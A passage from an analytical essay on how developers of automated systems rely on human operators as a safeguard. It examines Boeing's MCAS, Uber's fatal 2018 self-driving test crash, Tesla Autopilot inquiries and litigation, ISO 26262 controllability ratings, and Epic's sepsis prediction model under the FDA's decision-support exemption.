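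Boeing already had evidence that a pilot might react too slowly to a false activation. In November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to one in a simulator and judged the condition "catastrophic". "The reaction time was long," a Boeing employee wrote in an email that Fortune (2020) quotes. In July 2015, Boeing recorded that pilots typically reacted in about four seconds, and that a reaction of over ten seconds had been catastrophic because the pilot could not stop the aircraft from going too fast.

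Four seconds may therefore have been a fair estimate for a typical pilot in a simulator. But a safety analysis also has to cover slow pilots, and this fault was either major or catastrophic depending on how quickly the pilot responded. The House committee found that Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six updates of that record by 2018 but never gave it to the FAA, which had no specific rule requiring Boeing to do so.

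### What Boeing left out

The rating was not severe enough to require redundancy, such as input from a second sensor, so MCAS could not compare the two sensors. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found that nothing limited MCAS's authority to a level consistent with the rating. Boeing had analysed a case in which one sensor failed and the other gave a false reading, and had rated it catastrophic. It treated this as the worst case and did not update the analysis when it added MCAS, so it never examined what a single false reading could now do.

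In December 2015 one engineer asked whether they were "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures with the MCAS implementation". In June 2016, after MCAS had repeatedly undone a test pilot's trim inputs, an engineer asked what would happen if a reading was faulty. A colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down. Another thought the repeated activations were a safety matter only in that a pilot could fight MCAS and over time end up badly out of trim. Participants in a meeting that month decided there was "no need to redesign".

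Boeing later told the House committee in writing that its experts had considered that a faulty sensor might cause repeated activations, and had left the design alone because the crew could manage the condition with well-understood techniques. This is close to a direct admission that a developer left a known weakness in place because a person was there to handle it. However, the minutes of the meeting record a different reason: other systems would also be reacting to the failure, and MCAS was "small in comparison". Boeing gave the explanation about pilots after the crashes, when it had an interest in presenting the decision as carefully considered.

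The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing went against its own instructions for safe design by relying on pilots before considering whether to remove the hazard or add protective features or warnings. It also reported a perception that Boeing used its hazard reports to document designs it had already settled on. If that is right, the "major" rating meant that nothing in the process forced Boeing to reconsider using a single sensor, but it was not the reason Boeing chose one.

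Boeing also withheld information that pilots would have needed. On the morning of 30 March 2016, two senior managers approved the more powerful MCAS. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual and training material. The FAA official who approved the request did not know about the redesign, and the House committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot did.

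### What happened to the crews

The fault first appeared on 28 October 2018, on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A mechanic had just installed a refurbished sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. The stick shaker vibrated for the whole flight, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew how to cut power to the stabiliser's motor. They landed safely. The captain reported several of the alerts to maintenance staff, but not that the crew had used the cutout switches.

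The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft as Lion Air flight 610. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds and the pilots brought it back up. Five seconds after they finished, MCAS pushed it down again. They extended the flaps, which kept MCAS from acting, but retracted them about two minutes later. MCAS activated more than 20 times over the next six minutes. The NTSB found that the crew countered each activation, but countered the last few only partly. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

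The FAA responded on 7 November 2018 with an emergency directive that described the effects of a false sensor reading and instructed pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The first official remedy relied on the pilots again. Boeing began work on a software update while airlines continued to fly the MAX.

On 10 March 2019 the captain's sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the other sensor. The captain only partly corrected the first MCAS activation. After the second, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, as the directive required. But this left the stabiliser out of trim, and the nose still tended to drop. With the power off, pilots can move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel by hand, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that the wheel gets harder to turn as speed rises and the trim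 worsens. About half a minute before impact, the crew seem to have switched the power back on. They made two brief corrections, but five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

The Lion Air crew fought the software for minutes instead of deferring to it, so automation bias does not explain the crash. They did not know what was wrong, and too many warnings were going off at once. The NTSB compared their situation to that of the Air France 447 crew, who also faced a series of messages that did not point to the cause. Of the three crews known to have encountered the fault, only the one with an extra pilot survived. Three flights are too few to estimate a detection rate, but they are hard to reconcile with an analysis that held only if pilots failed no more than once in 10,000 cases.

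### Where the blame went

After the crashes, critics questioned the pilots' ability and the airlines' maintenance. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and the European Union had banned it from 2007 to 2016. The House committee answered that both captains had flown more than 5,000 hours on 737s. The Ethiopian first officer had flown only 207, but this also counts against Boeing's analysis, because Boeing had assumed that MAX pilots would have experience of the previous 737. The Joint Authorities Technical Review cited this first officer as an example of a pilot who had gone straight to the MAX.

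Within a year of the first crash, officials had turned their attention to the design. In September 2019 the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that the crews had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA assumed they would, and that his agency's report addressed those assumptions rather than the pilots' actions. Indonesia's final report on Lion Air 610, published the following month, criticised the reliance on a single sensor. The House committee's staff later blamed design flaws, faulty assumptions about pilots, and management failures at both Boeing and the FAA. According to CBS News, Boeing has acknowledged that its assumptions about response times were wrong.

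The pilots were therefore a moral crumple zone only briefly, if at all. A second crash, with a different airline and the same sequence of events, probably made it hard to keep blaming individuals. The early criticism of pilots also did not stop the repair, which Boeing had begun after the first crash. The belief that pilots could cope until the repair was ready may have done more harm, since the FAA did not ground the aircraft until 13 March 2019, after the second crash.

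The FAA's *737 MAX RTS Preliminary Summary* (2021) lists the single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands among the safety issues for Boeing to address before the MAX returned to service. Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says* reported that Boeing agreed to feed both sensors into MCAS and recommended simulator training for pilots. Boeing also promised to describe the system in its manuals. These changes all help pilots, but the second sensor matters most because it reduces how often they have to step in.

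### Cost, haste and delegated certification

Other pressures on Boeing could explain much of this without any complacency about pilots. The best documented is the cost of training. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX without simulator sessions. According to notes from a 2013 meeting, if Boeing emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". Employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system.

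This better explains why pilots knew nothing about MCAS than why the system used a single sensor. It also weakened the case for counting on pilots to intervene, because Boeing had a financial reason not to train them for the failure it relied on them to handle.

Schedule pressure is another possible explanation. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reports the committee's criticism that Boeing rushed the design to win orders. Haste could well explain why Boeing did not update its written safety assessment after it extended MCAS to low speeds. It is a weaker explanation for MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, which an engineer had questioned three months before the redesign.

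The FAA had also delegated much of the certification to Boeing. By November 2016, Boeing staff were responsible for 79 of the 91 certification plans. The FAA office overseeing them had 45 people, against about 1,500 in Boeing's certification organisation, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA. Four employees in that role knew about the ten-second result, and AirInsight quotes the House committee's finding of no evidence that any of them had told the FAA.

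According to the joint review, closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. But delegation explains why nobody stopped Boeing, not why Boeing chose the design. Even with closer oversight, the FAA might have missed the weakness in the four-second assumption, which came from its own guidance.

Boeing's KC-46, a refuelling tanker for the US Air Force, is evidence against blaming the pilots' presence alone. Boeing had already put a version of MCAS on the tanker, and the House committee reports that this version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had limited power. Pilots could deactivate it by pulling back on the control column. Boeing included these protections even though the tanker also had pilots. The two aircraft had different customers and purposes, so the comparison can't isolate the cause, but it shows that Boeing knew how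 to build a safer version. The record best supports the limited conclusion that counting on pilots let a single-sensor design pass an analysis that might otherwise have ruled it out, and that cost and haste gave Boeing reasons not to re-examine it.

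## Uber's 2018 test-car death and Tesla's Autopilot: drivers as the safeguard

Some drivers have had to back up software that its developer knew was unfinished, whereas airline pilots back up aircraft that a regulator has certified. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group owned the car, a modified Volvo XC90, and Uber's software was driving it. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, was in the driver's seat.

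### The last six seconds

Investigators reconstructed the crash from the car's data, which Uber gave them. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted; the car continues at 44 mph |
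| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
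| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, too late to steer around; the software suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Vasquez takes the wheel at 39 mph |

Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. She braked 0.7 seconds after the car hit Herzberg. The car had slowed slightly by then, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

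The software detected Herzberg early enough but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted that she would keep walking. It predicted an object's path partly from the typical goal of that kind of object, such as following the lane for a vehicle in a traffic lane. Uber's engineers had given pedestrians a goal only near crosswalks, and Herzberg was about 380 feet from the nearest one. The software could still have predicted her path from her movement, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new, stationary object, even though she was walking steadily across the road.

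The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but the car still didn't brake. Uber defined an emergency as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road, or a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second while it verified the hazard and calculated another path, or while the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. When the second ended, the car would brake if braking within Uber's limits could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

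The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests cars, re-enacted the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it.

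### What Uber left to the operator

Uber relied on the operator most openly for emergency braking. It said it introduced the one-second delay because false alarms would otherwise make the car swerve or brake violently for no reason. False alarms are a real engineering problem, but the delay is tolerable only if someone else handles genuine emergencies, and Uber gave that job to the operator. The NTSB's preliminary report, quoted in Fortune (2018), said the "vehicle operator is relied on to intervene and take action" and added that the system was not designed to alert the operator. Uber also expected operators to step in only when a collision was imminent, not merely because the software had misclassified something. An operator who followed this instruction would have had to let much of the available time pass before acting.

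Early news coverage said Uber had disabled Volvo's braking to reduce "erratic behavior", but Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that their radars worked on the same frequencies and that the car's brakes could not prioritise between commands from two systems. The operator's presence may still have made the loss of Volvo's braking seem acceptable. Lina Karam, a computer engineering professor at Arizona State University, told KJZZ (2018), a Phoenix radio station, that it seemed contradictory to count on an operator to be attentive while giving them other duties.

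Nobody at Uber appears to have used the operator to justify leaving jaywalkers out of the software's design. But Uber knew about the hazard, and its trainers used motorised dummies to teach operators to watch for it. Operators also told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers during tests. The company had therefore prepared its reviewers for a hazard that its software was not designed to anticipate. That resembles the neglect critics describe, although companies also run road tests to find such gaps, and engineers cannot close all of them at once.

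Uber meanwhile cut the number of people in each car from two to one. When Vasquez began training in 2017, one person watched the road from the driver's seat and another noted unusual events on a laptop. That September and October, Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed Uber to run more test cars. The driver now had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet. Cruise, a competitor affiliated with General Motors, used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019).

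Uber also made little effort to check whether operators were watching the road. Each car had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after somebody had reported a possible violation. Even so, these reviews caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. It had evidence that its main safeguard sometimes failed and could have used the recordings to estimate how often, but it did not. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez, who had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and received an award for her performance in late 2017. According to Streetsblog, Uber later acknowledged that it had underestimated how difficult the operators' job would be.

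Arizona also treated a person in the car as a substitute for the car's ability to handle a failure safely by itself. Under an executive order of 1 March 2018, a company testing cars with nobody inside had to declare in writing that the car could reach a reasonably safe state, such as a complete stop, if its driving system failed. Companies testing with a person in the car were exempt, and Uber made no declaration. The state had no process for verifying the declarations, so requiring one from Uber might have changed nothing.

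### Probable cause, prosecution and repairs

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. A television show was streaming on it the whole time. She looked down towards where she had put the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data did not support this.

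The NTSB listed three failings by Uber among the contributing factors: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's weak oversight of testing. The list does not separately include the software's failure to predict her path, which the NTSB criticised elsewhere in its findings. The board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, attributed "automation complacency" to Uber as well as to Vasquez. He thought the company had dropped the second person in the car because everything was going so well.

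Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Sheila Polk, the county attorney of neighbouring Yavapai County, decided whether to charge Uber because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with the company (Polk, 2019). She found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further (Fortune, 2019). Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Billeaud and Snow, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*). The court could reduce the offence, an "undesignated felony", to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*).

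This outcome closely fits Elish's account of the moral crumple zone, though Vasquez's degree of control fits it less well. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash, and Vasquez was breaking a rule she knew about. The board also described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. She could probably have saved Herzberg, but a company that puts hundreds of people in her position should expect some of them to stop watching.

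Uber repaired the system even though Vasquez was blamed for the crash. It suspended testing the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, almost two years before prosecutors charged her. By then it had changed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere and to keep an object's earlier positions when the classification changed. The car no longer waited a second before emergency braking, and it braked even if it could only soften a collision. Uber had also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's braking system could stay on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. Uber also went back to two people per car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

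Other pressures may have driven these repairs. Eight days after the crash, which had made news around the world, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test. But the speed of the repairs suggests that Uber could have fixed the gaps before the crash. The company reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the one-second delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, whereas before the crash it had tested at up to 45 mph.

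### How ISO 26262 gives credit for a driver

Uber had no formal safety plan, so its records contain nothing like Boeing's hazard ratings. The car industry has a standard way of crediting a driver's response. ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization first published in 2011, covers hazards that arise when a car's electrical or electronic systems malfunction. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would matter, and how likely the driver or others are to avoid the harm, which is called controllability.

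The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. The table shows how the level changes with controllability when the malfunction could kill and the situation occurs on almost every drive. The last column gives one of the standard's targets, the share of hardware failures that must not be able to cause the hazard by themselves.

| Drivers who can avoid the harm | Controllability class | Required level | Hardware target |
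|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 90% | C3 | ASIL D | 99% |
| 90% to 99% | C2 | ASIL C | 97% |
| 99% or more | C1 | ASIL B | 90% |
| Practically all | C0 | Ordinary quality management | None |

If engineers judge that 99% of drivers could cope with a fault, rather than fewer than 90%, the standard allows up to 10% of hardware failures to cause the hazard on their own, instead of 1%. It also asks for less rigorous software development and testing.

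Some designs deserve this credit, because an engineer can make a malfunction less dangerous by limiting the force of a steering motor so that practically any driver can hold the wheel against it. Engineers can also test a controllability rating, at least in principle, because its thresholds are much lower than the reliability Boeing needed from pilots. But the tests would have to be large. If 29 randomly chosen drivers all cope with a simulated fault, an experimenter can be 95% confident that at least 90% of drivers would. To be equally confident that at least 99% would, the experimenter needs about 300 drivers to cope without a single failure.

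The rating's assumptions about drivers are a bigger difficulty. Engineers using ISO 26262 normally assume a driver who is fit to drive, holds a licence and takes the care the law requires, though they must also consider foreseeable misuse. This is reasonable for someone who is steering, but less so for someone whose car has steered itself without trouble for months, because that person's attention depends partly on the system being assessed.

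Herzberg's death would have fallen largely outside the standard, because the car reported no sensor or system failure and the software did what Uber had designed it to do. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from systems that work as designed but are not capable enough. It also takes into account whether people can control the hazard, so it raises the same question of what to assume about drivers.

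### Autopilot: an investigation, a recall and a second inquiry

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and adjusts its speed to the traffic. Its reviewer is the customer driving the car, who has to keep watching and be ready to take over. Uber's operators had three weeks of training and could lose their jobs for using a phone, but Tesla's drivers need no special training and have no supervisor.

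Regulators knew early on that some of these drivers stopped watching. The NTSB listed inattention and overreliance on automation among the probable causes of Tesla crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. After the Williston crash, it recommended that six carmakers develop better ways to detect when drivers are disengaged and alert them.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, opened an investigation of Autopilot in August 2021 after several Teslas had hit stationary emergency vehicles. By the time it closed the investigation in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes and identified at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a part. In 59 of the 109 crashes with enough detail to judge what drivers could have seen, the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds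 before impact. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on drivers' engagement were too weak for a system that let them hand over so much of the driving.

The word "foreseeable" matters for the argument about complacency because, if a developer can predict that many drivers will stop watching, their inattention is a property of the product as well as a personal failing. NHTSA did not accept that the driver's duty to supervise made inattention solely the driver's problem.

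Tesla's remedy nevertheless concentrated on the driver. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States, without agreeing with NHTSA's analysis, and sent them a software update. The update made alerts more prominent, added checks on when drivers could use Autopilot's steering function, and suspended the function for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. It was not meant to make Autopilot better at detecting obstacles. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because cars with the update had crashed and drivers could reverse part of the remedy.

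Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a more capable system that drivers must also supervise, is under investigation for a problem closer to Uber's. NHTSA is examining nine crashes in which the software did not promptly alert drivers to take over when fog, glare or dust kept the cameras from detecting hazards. According to the Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026), the agency moved the case to a more serious stage in March 2026, which could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars. Tesla told regulators that three of the nine crashes would not have happened with its newer software. If so, Tesla kept improving a supervised system, which suggests that a driver's presence does not entirely remove the incentive to fix flaws.

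Tesla relies on cameras alone, while other developers of self-driving cars add radar or lidar, which measures distance with lasers. This may contribute to the weakness in fog. Cost or confidence in cameras probably explains Tesla's choice better than reliance on a driver does, because Tesla has made the same choice for cars that nobody drives. Its Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

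### The Benavides verdict

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla partly responsible for a crash that happened while the driver was not watching the road. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S through the Florida Keys with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car passed a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report. It ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

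Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, and the case was still pending in November 2026. The company maintains that McGee's recklessness caused the crash and that the car had no defect (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). It has also argued that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. The victims' side answers that the jury had enough evidence to find that the car was defective and that McGee had been misled about how safe Autopilot was (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). If Tesla misled McGee, it helped cause the inattention that it blames for the crash.

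Outside groups whose clients or members have money at stake have turned the appeal into a dispute about developers' incentives. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce warn that the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). A manufacturers' association objects that it would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages companies to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

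The economic model of De Chiara and colleagues partly supports the plaintiffs' lawyers, since a developer in that model spends on accuracy only if it must pay for harm. Tesla's $43 million is its third of the victims' losses, which implies a total of about $130 million. A developer that expects to pay for a third of the harm has only about a third of the incentive to prevent it. With the punitive damages, Tesla would pay nearly twice the total loss. That looks excessive if every similar crash leads to a verdict, but not if most victims settle for little or never sue.

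The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Tesla would then owe about $170 million in total, including its $43 million in compensation, which is still more than the whole loss. A bill in Florida's Senate would have restricted punitive damages against makers of driver-assistance systems in future cases, but it died in committee in March 2026.

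Vasquez and McGee were both distracted by a phone while a car drove itself, but only McGee's case ended with a finding of fault against the developer. Legal procedure explains part of the difference. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, so no jury had to divide the fault between the company and its operator, and a criminal court cannot assign a company a percentage of the fault. The Miami jury could, because its case was civil, and it still put about twice as much of the fault on McGee as on Tesla. Survey experiments can compare judgements of blame more directly because they describe the same crash to everyone and change only who or what was driving.

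## Epic's sepsis alert and the US exemption for software that clinicians can check

In hospitals, the reviewer is usually a doctor or nurse, and US law can exempt software from medical-device regulation on the ground that they can check its advice. Epic Systems, the largest supplier of electronic records to American hospitals, sells a sepsis alert. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before anyone outside the company had published a test of it. The first independent test found that the alert missed two-thirds of cases.

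### How the alert reached clinicians

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States. Treatment works better the earlier it starts, so hospitals want a warning before the signs are obvious. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, after developing and validating it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model is a logistic regression, a formula that assigns fixed weights to entries in a patient's record and converts the weighted total into a risk score.

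*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes how Epic's updated model ran at four health systems. The software recalculated each patient's score, from 0 to 100, every 15 minutes and alerted staff when a score was high. A clinician who gets an alert decides whether to examine the patient, order tests or start antibiotics.

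The clinician can therefore dismiss a false alarm. But when the model misses a case, no alert appears, and the clinician has to notice the sepsis unaided.

The model was part of a record system that hospitals already used, which presumably made it easy to adopt. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly introduce such tools without testing them on their own patients. Epic kept the formula proprietary, so outsiders could not easily examine it.

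### The Michigan test

In June 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues published what they described as the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They checked how well the model had predicted sepsis in 38,455 past hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. The stays ran from December 2018 to October 2019, and 2,552 of them (7%) involved sepsis, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

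Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's model scored 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 given in Epic's own documents.

An AUC covers every possible alert threshold, but a hospital has to choose one. At Michigan's threshold, which was within the range Epic suggested, the model flagged 33% of the stays with sepsis and 17% of those without it. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. Of the unflagged stays, 95% were free of sepsis, according to an editorial in the same journal (Habib, 2021). Because 93% of all stays were free of sepsis, a clinician learned little from the absence of an alert.

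These percentages imply that the model flagged about 7,000 stays, or 18% of the total. Roughly 840 involved sepsis, and 6,100 were false alarms. Another 1,700 patients with sepsis set off no alert. The model also rarely found cases that staff had not noticed, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reported.

Clinicians do not seem to have deferred to the model much. According to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*, it sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off. Ignoring the alerts is understandable when seven out of eight are wrong, but a doctor who ignores them all also ignores the correct ones.

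### Epic's defence and the second version

Epic disputed the study, and part of the disagreement was over what counts as sepsis. One of the Michigan researchers said Epic was not wrong in its own analysis but had defined sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The two sides also disagreed about when sepsis begins. Timing matters because a warning that arrives after doctors have started treatment may count as a correct prediction without helping the patient.

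The first model was prone to this problem because it used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the order could raise the score that was supposed to warn that doctor. In 2026, Wong and colleagues listed this input among the likely reasons the model performed worse in outside tests than in Epic's own.

Epic's supporters could also point to a more favourable study from MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, and Case Western Reserve University. Epic's director of nursing informatics, Emily Barey, discussed it in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. The randomised trial examined how quickly emergency department patients received antibiotics when warnings went to pharmacists as well as doctors. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, since a mediocre predictor may still speed up treatment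 if staff respond to it well.

In later tests of the first version, AUCs ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A 2023 study found that it missed more cases and gave later warnings than two simpler scoring systems (Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*).

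A meta-analysis by researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, found that the model's average AUC was 0.65, below the range Epic had reported. Epic replied that most of the studies covered its first-generation models (TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*). That is a fair reason not to judge its current product by the average, but the average can still be used to judge the earlier product, which hospitals used for years.

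Epic released the second version in November 2022 (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). It combines many decision trees, and Epic trains it to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition based on organ dysfunction and suspected infection. Epic recommends training the model on a hospital's own data before clinical use, according to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. Epic told Becker's that Sepsis-3 did not exist when the company developed the first model. But the definition dates from 2016, so this explains the original design better than Epic's use of an older definition until 2022.

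The new version is clearly better. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues compared both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems.

| Measure | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, range across the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged encounters with sepsis, at a threshold that catches 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, roughly matched the outside results. But staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed in the next 12 hours. The model also needs a blood count to give a reliable score in the first hour. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour before a count was available, and the researchers had to exclude them.

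The improvement may be somewhat overstated. Sepsis-3 cases are identified partly from the tests and antibiotics that doctors order, so an alert that prompts those orders can appear more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large distortion less likely. They would have preferred to run both versions without showing alerts to clinicians, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

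Epic's separate model for children has done much worse. In a study of 166,943 emergency visits at eight New York facilities, it identified 36% of 189 sepsis cases, and 3% of its alerts were correct. The researchers warned that hospitals relying on it to meet screening mandates may get "a false sense of security" (TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases*). Such hospitals use the software to catch sepsis that clinicians miss, while the developer can count on those clinicians to catch the software's mistakes.

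### The exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In December 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device in section 3060(a) of the 21st Century Cures Act, according to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To be excluded, software must meet all four criteria in the table. The second column is a judgement based on how the sepsis model works, not an FDA ruling.

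| Criterion | Epic's sepsis model |
|---|---|
| It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or signals or patterns from monitoring equipment | Arguable: it uses laboratory results and vital signs, but takes them from the patient's record |
| It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's data or clinical guidelines | Met |
| It supports a health professional, or gives recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition | Probably met |
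| It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on it | Doubtful: the formula is proprietary and sepsis leaves little time for review |

The fourth criterion gives the developer legal credit for human intervention. Unlike a car engineer applying ISO 26262, the developer does not have to estimate how often the person will succeed. The statute, as quoted in FDA guidance (2026), refers to what the software is "intended for", so a program could satisfy the criterion by displaying its reasons clearly, even if busy clinicians seldom read them.

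The law firm Frier Levitt explains that a developer whose software qualifies for the exemption avoids the FDA's premarket review and the rest of device regulation. Device makers must report deaths and serious injuries linked to their products after they go on sale. Exempt developers don't have that duty, so the FDA has one less way of learning that a program is failing.

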